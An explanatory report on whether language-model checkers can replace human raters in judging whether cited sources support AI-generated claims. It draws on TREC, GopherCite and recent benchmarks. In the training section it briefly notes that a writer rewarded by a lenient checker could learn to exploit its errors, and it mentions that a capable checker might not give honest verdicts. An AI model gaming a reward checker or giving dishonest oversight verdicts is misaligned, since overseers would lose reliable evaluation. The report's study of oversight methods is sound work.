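# Can automatic support checkers replace human evidence checking in AI oversight?

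## What a support check is and what replacing the human would mean

AI systems that answer questions from web pages usually cite their sources. A support check is a judgement about whether a cited source backs the statement that cites it. A reader makes this judgement when she opens the link and compares the two texts. Researchers who want to know how well a system cites pay annotators to make it thousands of times. Developers now also give the same pairs of statement and source to a language model and use its judgement instead.

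The verdicts matter for AI oversight, which means finding and correcting what a capable system gets wrong, because developers use them to compare systems, train them and hold back bad answers. In *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that developers of systems that cite sources still relied mostly on human evaluation, which was slow and expensive. Models have since taken over much of this work, and people disagree about how much of it they should do. One position is to replace the human raters entirely, another is to keep them, and a third is to let the model judge the cases where it is confident and pass the rest to a person.

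Here, the writer is the AI model that produced an answer and its citations, and a claim is one statement in that answer that someone can check against a source. A checker is a model that takes a claim and its source and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. A human rater gives the same verdict by reading the claim and the source.

### One claim through the check

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, explain support with a short exchange. A user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was at the time, and the system answers 25. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release month.

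A support check first turns the answer into a list of claims. A rater can't judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who was 25 and when, so the claim is rewritten with context from the conversation: "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Longer answers also need splitting, and methods differ. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public evaluation of systems that retrieve documents and write cited answers from them, in which each sentence got one verdict per source. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model broke each answer into single facts. A sentence with two sound facts and one invented one gets a middling grade under the first method, and two passes and a fail under the second.

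The next step is to get the cited text. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, wrote a program that pairs claims with links and downloads the pages. It assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. The TREC organisers allowed up to 20 citations per sentence but had the budget to judge only the first, so a claim whose evidence was in the second source would fail.

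The checker then reaches a verdict. Rashkin and colleagues' test is whether a reader could properly say "according to this source" and add the claim. In the Harrison example she could, although she has to work out his age from two dates. They also give a harder case, in which a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy, which not every reader will know.

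TREC used three grades. A passage gives full support if it covers all the information in the sentence, partial support if it covers some of it, and no support if it covers none. If the system had added that Harrison's album sold well, the sentence would have dropped to partial support, because the paragraph doesn't mention sales.

Raters can reach different verdicts even when they have written definitions. One TREC answer said Taylor Swift had grown less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices. The cited passage quoted an acquaintance who called her "way less naive" now. The human rater marked no support, while the model GPT-4o marked partial support. GPT-4o's verdict seems better under the written definitions.

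The three grades also do not distinguish a source that is silent on a claim from one that contradicts it. Some checkers do, such as the one in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which labels claims "supported", "insufficient" or "contradictory". In an example of outright contradiction from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms links to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum.

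### Verbatim, supported, true

A cited quotation raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the words appear in the source, whether they support the claim, and whether the claim is true.

A program can determine whether a quotation appears in its source. DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), answered questions with a claim and a quoted passage. As it generated the text, a constraint allowed only exact strings from the retrieved document inside the quotation marks. Without the constraint, an early version quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. A program can also test whether a link opens. This is useful because, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), between 3% and 13% of the cited web addresses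 in its sample were fabricated.

Deciding whether quoted words support a claim takes judgement. Even an exact quotation can mislead when taken out of context. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found this fault in 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracts that two research systems pulled from single documents.

An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Menick and colleagues gave GopherCite questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Few pages say that the drink doesn't make wings grow, so a system that must quote a source will struggle to find text that supports the true answer.

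Rashkin and colleagues deliberately kept truth out of the support judgement. Menick and colleagues told their raters that the evidence must convince them the whole answer is true, and to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it to be false, but the wings answer still passed. In medicine, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats the adequacy of the source (its study design, its date, the patients it covers) as a separate question. Even a perfect support checker would leave open whether a claim is true and whether its source is adequate.

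### How often citations fail

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents on 130 queries and scored every pair of claim and link on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page backed the facts in the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations were factually backed. For GPT-5.4, 94% of citations were on topic and 48% were factually backed. They also varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. When the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of factually backed citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while most links still worked and most pages were still on topic.

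These scores come from a checker, and the team reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. The errors likely go in both directions. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a different study, the model judge was usually more lenient than the researchers when they disagreed, and similar leniency here would make the true figures worse. But the procedure also assigns each citation to every uncited sentence before it, so some sources are checked against claims the writer never meant them to support, and a claim that needs two sources together fails against each one alone. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites another evaluation in which 78% to 94% of commercial research agents' citations were accurate, so the level depends a good deal on the procedure. The decline with deeper searching is stronger evidence because the same checker scored every setting.

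Results from real use are similar. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. Across both settings, the citation right next to a claim supported 30% to 46% of claims. Many others were supported by a different citation or by a page the system had retrieved but never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the system had found.

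A failed check often means that a citation is missing or misplaced, even though the information is sound. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system, in which several models pass notes to one another. Of the errors in its final reports, 84.7% arose in the component that assembles the text, and roughly 31% of that component's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation faults, such as a claim with no citation or only some of the citations it needed. Their checker matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the split is approximate.

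### Kinds of checker

Developers build three kinds of checker. An entailment model is a fairly small network that classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A fine-tuned classifier has been further trained specifically on support or hallucination, and often returns a score between 0 and 1. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model given the rating instructions in plain words, as GPT-4o was at TREC. Larger models do not always perform better. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues entered several kinds of checker in a contest for automatic judges, and an off-the-shelf entailment model beat all the other submissions.

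### Three jobs for a verdict

Support checks are most often used to score systems, where the evaluator averages the verdicts and nobody acts on a single one. TREC counted full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. If an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting source, one with a partly supporting source and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5 out of 2 citations, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5 out of 3 sentences, or 0.5. Some mistakes cancel out in these averages, and the evaluator often needs only to rank the systems. Tran and colleagues scored their entries by ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 when they are unrelated. Their winning entry reached 0.56 against a ranking from human annotators.

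The second job, supplying a training reward, is more delicate because the writer changes in response to the verdicts. In GopherCite, an early example, raters saw a question with two candidate answers, each made up of a claim and a quotation. They marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported the claim, then chose the answer they preferred. The team kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' preferences on 85% of test items.

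These ratings entered the training at two points. The writer first learned by imitating answers that raters had marked both plausible and supported. Then 33,242 rated pairs were used to train a reward model, a separate network of 7 billion parameters that learned to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. As a side task, it predicted, yes or no, whether an answer was both supported and plausible. The two tasks counted equally in its training. GopherCite then went through reinforcement learning, in which a system produces answers and adjusts itself towards those that score well, with the reward model's output as the score. Leung and colleagues describe GopherCite as having a dedicated support model whose binary verdicts served as the reward. This does not match the 2022 paper, in which support judgements shaped the reward mainly through a prediction of human preference.

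The simpler design that Leung and colleagues describe is closer to what developers do now. Developers write a list of criteria, have a language model grade the output on each one, and use the grades as the reward. If the checker regularly accepts a certain kind of unsupported claim, the writer is rewarded for producing it and could learn to exploit the error.

A verdict can also screen individual answers before anyone relies on them. GopherCite could return "I don't know" whenever its reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. On a set of short factual questions, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported when it attempted every question, and more than 90% when it attempted only the 70% of questions where its answers scored highest. Errors don't cancel out in this use, because each wrongly accepted answer goes straight to the person who asked.

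### Three degrees of replacement

Replacing the human can mean that no human reads anything. People still choose the checker and write its instructions, but its verdicts stand.

Replacing the human can also mean that the checker decides every item and human raters audit a random sample to estimate how often it errs. Amani and colleagues did this and found 93% agreement on their sample. An audit doesn't correct wrong verdicts outside the sample, though a bad result can persuade the developer to change the checker.

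Or humans may read only what the checker escalates. The checker gives each verdict a confidence score, meant to track the chance that the verdict is right, and every item that scores below a set threshold goes to a human rater. Coverage is the share of items the checker decides alone, so with 1,000 claims and 90% coverage, raters read 100. The arrangement depends on calibration, meaning that verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Leung and colleagues did something similar when preparing labels for their benchmark. Six models judged 1,248 items, and a person settled the 378 on which the models disagreed, although that person also looked over the unanimous ones.

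TREC also tried showing raters GPT-4o's label and having them correct it where they disagreed. This changes the raters' work but doesn't replace them, because they still read every item.

### Counting the errors

Evaluators test a checker by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts treated as correct for the comparison. These labels usually come from human raters. The following table shows invented results for 100 claims, with partial support counted as unsupported.

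| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: supported | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Reference label: unsupported | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The false pass rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false reject rate is the share of supported claims that it rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Leung and colleagues call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

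The checker agrees with the reference on 88 of the 100 claims, but a checker that accepted everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts. Both would accept by chance in 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.672 of cases and both would reject in 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032, so p_e is 0.704. Kappa is 0.176 / 0.296, or about 0.59. The checker that accepts everything has a kappa of 0 and a false pass rate of 100%.

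How much a given error rate matters depends on what the checker is used for. The checker in the table gives a nearly accurate score for the system as a whole, reporting that 84% of the claims have support when the reference labels give 80%. But it is poor at screening individual claims, because it passes 8 of the 20 unsupported ones.

A checker's results also depend on the mix of claims. Suppose the same checker, with the same two error rates, is given 100 claims of which only 20 have support. It accepts 19 of those and 32 of the 80 unsupported ones, so most of the claims it accepts now lack support. Agreement falls to 67% and kappa to about 0.35. Such a low share of supported claims is realistic for a deliberately hard test. In the benchmark of Leung and colleagues, the cited source backed the facts in only 18.4% of the pairs.

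## The case for replacing human raters

People who want checkers to replace human raters argue that checkers should be compared with human checking as it happens in practice. An expert who read every cited page in full might well judge better than a model, but nobody can supply that for every citation in every answer. Developers can buy only a limited number of hours from people who read quickly, check some of the citations and make mistakes. On this view, a checker only needs to do as well as these raters, and if it does, its speed and low price are reason enough to use it.

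Researchers can test this by giving the same claims and sources to a model and to the raters available to a project. The TREC 2024 study is the largest such test of support checking in this report, and its budget problems also illustrate the argument from cost.

### How much people can read

The human verdicts at TREC came from assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the conference. Teams submitted 146 runs, each consisting of one system's answers to all the questions. The organisers couldn't afford to judge them all, so they chose the two runs that each team had ranked highest in each of two tasks, 45 in total. Thakur and colleagues report that the assessors covered 36 questions. The same budget limited them to judging one citation per sentence. The organisers' own GPT-4o baseline wrote about 14 sentences per answer, so an answer of that length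 could have 280 citations, and the assessors would read 14 of them.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in 2025. The assessors had time to judge retrieved documents from only three runs per team and covered 22 of the 105 questions. They again judged only the first citation in each sentence.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people online to fact-check single sentences with the help of web searches. The raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) collected 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had backed with YouTube videos. At the raters' pace, one human reading of each claim would take about 474 hours, and probably far longer,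 because someone would have to find the right moment in each video. The two researchers had three models judge every claim from the transcripts.

Expert checking is expensive. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts earned $31 an hour on average and took 90 minutes to assess three reports on one question. In that time they checked five to eight central claims in each report and also marked other aspects of its quality. Roughly $46 therefore paid for verdicts on 15 to 24 claims, fewer than a single research report can contain.

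The need to replace human raters is greatest in training. An evaluator can collect human verdicts once and reuse them, but a system in reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers that nobody has rated. GopherCite used a reward model in place of human raters at that stage.

### An early claim to beat human raters

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), gives an early and influential version of the argument. They built a system called SAFE, in which a language model splits a long answer into single facts, runs Google searches on each one and decides whether the results support it. They ran it on about 16,000 facts that crowd workers had already labelled for an earlier project, and SAFE agreed with the crowd workers on 72% of them. The researchers themselves then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE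 also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It measured something closer to truth than to support, because SAFE searched for its own evidence instead of judging a source the writer had picked. SAFE's developers also decided who had won each disagreement. But later work followed the study's pattern of comparing the model with raters who can be hired in bulk and having a third party review only the cases where the two disagree. Jain and colleagues found a similar gap using labels from more careful raters as the standard. Their AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, and individual crowd raters were right on 75.1%.

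### GPT-4o against trained assessors

TREC was a harder test because NIST trained its assessors for the task. The organisers chose 36 questions from Bing's search logs that need a long answer and allow several points of view. The prompt for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, listed the same three grades. The model saw one sentence and one passage at a time and returned a label without an explanation. For 22 questions, the assessors judged 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch, and for the other 14 they judged 4,165 pairs while they could see GPT-4o's label.

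When the assessors graded from scratch, their grades matched GPT-4o's on 56% of the pairs. The table shows the distribution of verdicts as percentages of the 6,742 pairs.

| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: no support | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
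| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

Kappa for this table works out at about 0.33, which is low. If partial support counts as unsupported, agreement rises to 74% and kappa to about 0.47. GPT-4o then accepts about a quarter of the claims the assessors rejected and rejects about a quarter of those they accepted.

GPT-4o also graded more generously than the assessors. Its grade was higher in 31% of the pairs and lower in 13%. Of the pairs in which the assessors found no support at all, GPT-4o agreed on only two in five. On TREC's scoring, the assessors' grades averaged 0.53 per pair and GPT-4o's averaged 0.64. If the assessors were right, GPT-4o's score would have overstated the quality of the citations.

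The case for replacement rests more on how similarly human raters and GPT-4o ranked the competing systems. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports a Kendall's tau between the two rankings of 0.88 for precision and 0.89 for recall when each run's score was averaged over the 22 questions. GPT-4o's generous grading did little harm here because it raised most runs' scores together. When each run's score on each question counted separately, tau fell to 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall.

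An evaluator could have used GPT-4o to rank the 45 systems by how well they cite and reached nearly the same ranking as human raters did, but GPT-4o would have been a much less reliable guide to whether one particular answer is well supported. Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They call it a reliable surrogate for human judges on whole runs, but note that the scores still scatter on single questions.

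### Rereading the disagreements

Low agreement between GPT-4o and human assessors could come from errors by either. To find out which was wrong, Thakur and colleagues sampled 15 disagreements per question, 537 pairs in all, and had an independent human judge label them from scratch. Where the assessors had worked without help, the judge matched GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the assessor's 31%. Where they had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures were 52% and 37%. The judge's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.29 in the first condition and 0.27 in the second, and with the assessors it was -0.03 and 0.07.

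Supporters of replacement can fairly take this as evidence that some of the 44% disagreement came from the assessors' mistakes. But the kappas don't estimate how good the assessors are over all 6,742 pairs, because the sample contains only pairs that GPT-4o and the assessor had labeled differently. Whenever the independent judge agrees with one of them, she must disagree with the other, which partly explains why the assessors' kappas are near zero.

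The sample allows a rough estimate of the accuracy gap between GPT-4o and the assessors, assuming the independent judge was always right. The two disagreed on 44% of pairs. GPT-4o was correct on 51% of those, which adds about 22 points to its overall accuracy, and the assessors were correct on 31%, which adds about 14. They gave identical labels on the other 56% of pairs, so those pairs don't affect the gap, and GPT-4o comes out about 9 points ahead. The accuracy of each remains unknown because it depends on how many of the shared labels were correct. If all of them were, GPT-4o scored 78% and the assessors 70%. If a quarter were wrong, the scores drop to 64% and 56%.

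Even the 9-point lead depends on one person's judgments. The independent judge was more generous than both the assessors and GPT-4o. She marked half of the sample as full support, while the assessors marked 47% as no support and GPT-4o marked about half as partial support. Some of her agreement with GPT-4o may reflect a looser reading of the instructions.

The team also gave the sample to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using GPT-4o's prompt. Llama's labels agreed with GPT-4o's more closely (kappa 0.60) than the human's did (0.46). This adds little to the case for GPT-4o, because two models that misread a passage in the same way would also agree.

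### The mistakes each side made

The assessors' mistakes seem to come from tired or hurried reading. Sometimes they marked a sentence as unsupported when the passage stated it outright in the middle or near the end. One answer said that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The assessor marked no support, although the passage gave both ages as 19 and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Occasionally assessors marked full support when the passage contained nothing relevant. One did so for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles, where GPT-4o correctly marked no support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors in such cases relied on what they already knew about the topic.

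GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated related terms, such as police and security specialists, as equivalent. It sometimes missed information at the end of a sentence and rated a claim as fully supported when the passage only partly covered it. It also rated sentences as partly supported when they only shared a theme with the passage.

That last fault matters because, as Onweller and colleagues found, research agents usually cite pages that are on topic but often don't support the specific facts. A checker that gives half marks for a shared theme will be lenient towards these citations. People's lapses of attention affect good and bad citations more haphazardly, and a second reader can often catch them. Running GPT-4o again with the same prompt would be much less likely to correct its leniency.

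### When assessors see the label

On the 14 questions where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, exact agreement rose to 72%, and kappa works out at about 0.57. The two conditions covered different questions, so part of the rise could come from easier material rather than from assessors taking a second look.

Seeing the label may also have led assessors to reread text they had overlooked, which would be an improvement given how they tended to err, or to defer to GPT-4o on borderline cases. The biggest change was in pairs that GPT-4o marked as partial support and the assessor marked as no support, which fell from 15.1% to 8.5%. Either explanation could account for this. Pairs that GPT-4o marked as full support and the assessor marked as no support stayed at about 6%, so assessors still overruled the model when they thought it was badly wrong.

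The independent re-check can't distinguish between the two accounts. If an assessor wrongly deferred to GPT-4o, the pair counted as an agreement, and the re-check sampled only disagreements. There is some reason to expect that assessors did defer, since Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant that displayed its verdict. The 56% figure is therefore the better measure of whether GPT-4o can replace an assessor. The 72% figure describes a person and a model working together, and the person still reads every pair.

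The rankings matched less closely in this condition even though the labels matched more often. Kendall's tau was 0.79 for precision and 0.82 for recall. This is probably because each run's score averaged over 14 questions instead of 22, which makes the ranking noisier.

### Newer checkers, smaller tests

Researchers have since tested other checkers against people, usually as one step in a study of something else. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) covers citation failures in models that search the web, and uses GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of TREC's judge, as its checker. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models can back clinical claims with verbatim quotations, and uses a DeepSeek model as its checker. The table compares these two with three of the studies already described. The last column shows how well people agreed with one another, where a study measured this. Krippendorff's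 alpha is a measure like kappa that can handle more than two raters.

| Study | Checker | What people judged | Checker against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 200 items for each of five tasks | kappa 0.79 to 0.88 | alpha at least 0.81 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 pairs of claim and quotation | kappa 0.86 and 0.81 | kappa 0.85 |
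| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 102 claims and 101 claims | 80% to 95% agreement | 88% on 49 claims |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences | 76% agreement, kappa 0.62 | kappa 0.71 |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 claims | 69% on full support, 75% on single citations | |

Most of these figures are well above TREC's. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a model and an expert auditor who checked citations in Chinese legal research reports. In the clinical study, the checker agreed with each annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, as the argument for replacement requires.

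Hirsch and colleagues' checker fell a little short of that. Two graduate students labeled each sentence independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. The checker's kappa against the settled labels was 0.62, below the 0.71 between the two students, even though the settled labels should contain fewer errors than one student's. The task was also harder, since it had six possible labels, including several kinds of citation fault. With only 50 sentences, the observed agreement of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 86%.

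Newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, reached a kappa of at least 0.79 on all five tasks, which suggests that other factors matter too. Studies differ in their categories, instructions and choice of items, and each can change measured agreement a good deal. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 15 researchers judged the 80 claims and often found the ones from a system called Elicit confusing. Without those claims, agreement rose from 69% to 75% on full support and from 75% to 81% on single citations, so unclear writing accounted for part of the apparent gap between people and model.

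The direction of the errors varies too. In 85% of that study's disagreements about full support, the model accepted a claim that the researchers would not. The clinical checker was stricter than both annotators. It differed from one on six pairs and from the other on eight, and gave the lower grade every time. So model checkers aren't inherently lenient, and a developer has to measure leniency for the particular model and prompt.

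Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit shows that the share of claims labeled unsupported can vary widely with the choice of checker. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast labeled 3.7% to 6.5% of the claims unsupported, depending on the subject area. GPT-5.2 labeled 12.2% to 18.7% unsupported, mostly because it more often judged that a claim overstated its source. All three had agreed with the human annotators on at least 80% of the sampled claims.

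The two researchers' sampling makes the checkers' false pass rates hard to know. Gemini 3 Flash had accepted about half of the sampled claims and flagged the other half. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims among 101, and Gemini 3 Flash had flagged all 46. But the sample included only about 50 of the more than 11,000 claims that Gemini 3 Flash accepted in the full audit. Finding no errors in 50 claims can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, the checker would have missed more unsupported claims than it flagged.

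Supporters of replacement can reasonably answer that this problem would take little work to fix. If raters read 300 randomly chosen accepted claims and found no errors, the highest plausible error rate among accepted claims would drop to about 1%. Reading them would take roughly twelve hours at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters.

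## The case for keeping human raters

Even people who accept that human raters sometimes miss evidence may want to keep them, for four reasons. First, automatic checkers do worst on the claims that are hardest to judge. Second, a checker that only tests whether a source supports a claim will miss errors in the source itself. Third, people have to decide what counts as adequate support. Fourth, a highly capable checker might not give honest verdicts.

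Some of these reasons have more evidence behind them than others. Several teams have measured how well checkers handle hard claims, and one has run a large experiment on faulty sources, though not with support checkers. The arguments about standards and honesty rest mostly on principle, and Jain and colleagues make them in the discussion of their fact-checking study.

### Missed details

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) pooled seven existing collections of human-labelled claims, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and tested the models of the time on them. It scored each model by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. F1 for supported claims is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted claims that have support and the share of supported claims that the model accepts, and F1 for unsupported claims is calculated the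 same way. Even after further training on 13,000 of these examples, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%.

GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of only 59% on a collection of questions written by specialists, even when told to reason step by step. It wrongly accepted 26% of all the claims. Only half of the claims lacked support, so it accepted about 53% of the unsupported ones.

The team then read 321 mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. The model had overlooked or misread a detail in 66% of them. One claim described a man as a former important member of the Party who "became a traitor". The source described a Party leader who fell out of favour with the regime, and GPT-3.5 treated the two as equivalent.

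Another 26.8% arose because the raters had seen the whole web page and the model had seen only an extract, so it's often unclear who was wrong. The analysis isn't always reliable either. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, and the extract said that by 2026 Ireland would have been absent from the finals for 24 years. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, and Li and colleagues thought this was because the extract couldn't support it. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the raters were right and the model had failed to do the subtraction.

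Much better models have since replaced these, but they still make errors on difficult material. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) covers support checks on sources that aren't only text. The best model in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 73.1% on 917 human-labeled examples, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.9%.

### Eight checkers and one long report

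The Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, by Leung and colleagues, is the most detailed recent test. They generated a long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to beekeeping, and then damaged about 60% of its cited claims in 19 ways, such as changing dates, swapping cause and effect, inflating numbers, and pointing links at real pages on the wrong subject. Eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged all 624 resulting pairs of claim and citation.

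On factual support, F1 for supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. The confidence intervals all overlapped, so the test can't show which of the eight models is best. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, and price didn't predict accuracy. False reject rates varied far more than F1, from 0.18 to 0.47.

The table shows how much error counts can differ even when F1 scores are similar. The counts are reconstructed from the F1 scores, the false reject rates and the 115 pairs that had support.

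| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Supported claims accepted | 94 | 61 |
| Supported claims rejected | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 71 | 12 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 438 | 497 |
| False reject rate | 18% | 47% |
| False pass rate | 14% | 2% |

GPT-OSS 120B rejected nearly half of the good citations. GPT-5.4-mini kept most of them, but 43% of the claims it accepted had no support. Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the main failure on this task is rejecting good citations holds for GPT-OSS 120B but not for GPT-5.4-mini, which wrongly accepted more than three times as many citations as it wrongly rejected.

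The eight models caught most of the planted errors. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest ones, such as a finding credited to the wrong person or a number quietly understated, and nearly all of the outright negations. However, the team had left about 40% of the claims unaltered, and only 18.4% of the pairs had support, so more than half of the unaltered claims also lacked support. The detection rates don't cover these failures, which are probably closer to what a writer produces by itself, where the page is on the right subject but doesn't contain the facts.

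Supporters of human raters can also point to the 115 pairs on which the six models behind the team's labels disagreed about factual support. A person settled these cases, and each model agreed with that person's verdict on between 43% and 67% of them, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

These figures make the models look worse than they are, because a pair counted as contested only if the models disagreed on it. All six matched the final label on the other 509 pairs, so each model agreed with it on roughly 90% to 94% of the whole set. But on almost a fifth of the pairs, the verdict depended heavily on which model the developer had picked, so the overall agreement is less reassuring for screening individual claims.

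The benchmark is limited to one document, which its makers designed to be difficult. Its labels started from the verdicts of six models, which can tilt the scores towards similar models. Two of the eight checkers, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were among those six, and Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 on factual support. The team tried only one prompt for each question. Its members all work at the consultancy PwC, and no outside group has repeated the test.

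The biggest gap is that nobody gave the same 624 pairs to ordinary human raters. People might also reject a third of the good citations, especially when the evidence is deep in a long page. Raters do improve, which slightly strengthens the case for keeping them. When Jain and colleagues returned to their crowd raters, who by then had more practice, individual accuracy had risen to 82.7%, still below the AI rater's.

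### A useful alarm and a poor gate

Legal work gives a better idea of what a checker's weakness on hard claims means in practice. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model drafts an answer to a legal question and a second copy of the same model checks each claim against the passage it cites. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 of the claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The checker flagged 88% of the claims that the annotators thought had too little support, and 80% of its flags were right.

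The audit also graded claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported, or attached to the wrong rule. These grades agreed only weakly with the annotators', and the developers treat the audit's grades as advisory.

An earlier version of the system used the audit to decide whether a draft was good enough, with a pass mark of 0.95. Almost every draft failed and was sent back for rewriting, which made the answers worse. With the audit, 48.1% of answers were correct and cited only passages the system had retrieved, compared with 70.8% when a simple check of the draft's structure was used instead. A checker like this could help a lawyer choose which claims to look at first, but it rejects too many drafts to be used alone.

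The model is fairly small, with about 30 billion parameters, and a stronger one might grade better. The result still matters for training, because a checker that rejects many good citations gives a writer little reason to cite carefully.

### When the source is wrong

An accurate citation of a bad source passes a support check. People who favor human raters say a person might notice that the source is unsound. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice unsound sources.

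The two Amazon researchers wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model read each thread and gave one estimate. One source, an analyst, sometimes gave only a figure and sometimes added a sensible description of the method. In some versions the description came with valid statistics, and in others with impossible ones. For example, the analyst might report 75% retention from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide, and the analyst would need millions of customers to get one so narrow.

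Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as (ŷ − c) / (a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. Influence is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one thread the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst said 49%, again with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, then estimated 52% to 55%, which puts the analyst's influence between 0.82 and 0.91.

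Across six models, the analyst had more influence when the message included valid statistics than when it only described the method. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. Yet when asked to review the statistics in the analyst's message by itself, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The models mostly didn't use this ability when they had several sources to combine. They were much worse at detecting a subtler fault, a p-value too small for the experiment to have produced, which the best model spotted in 23% of reviews.

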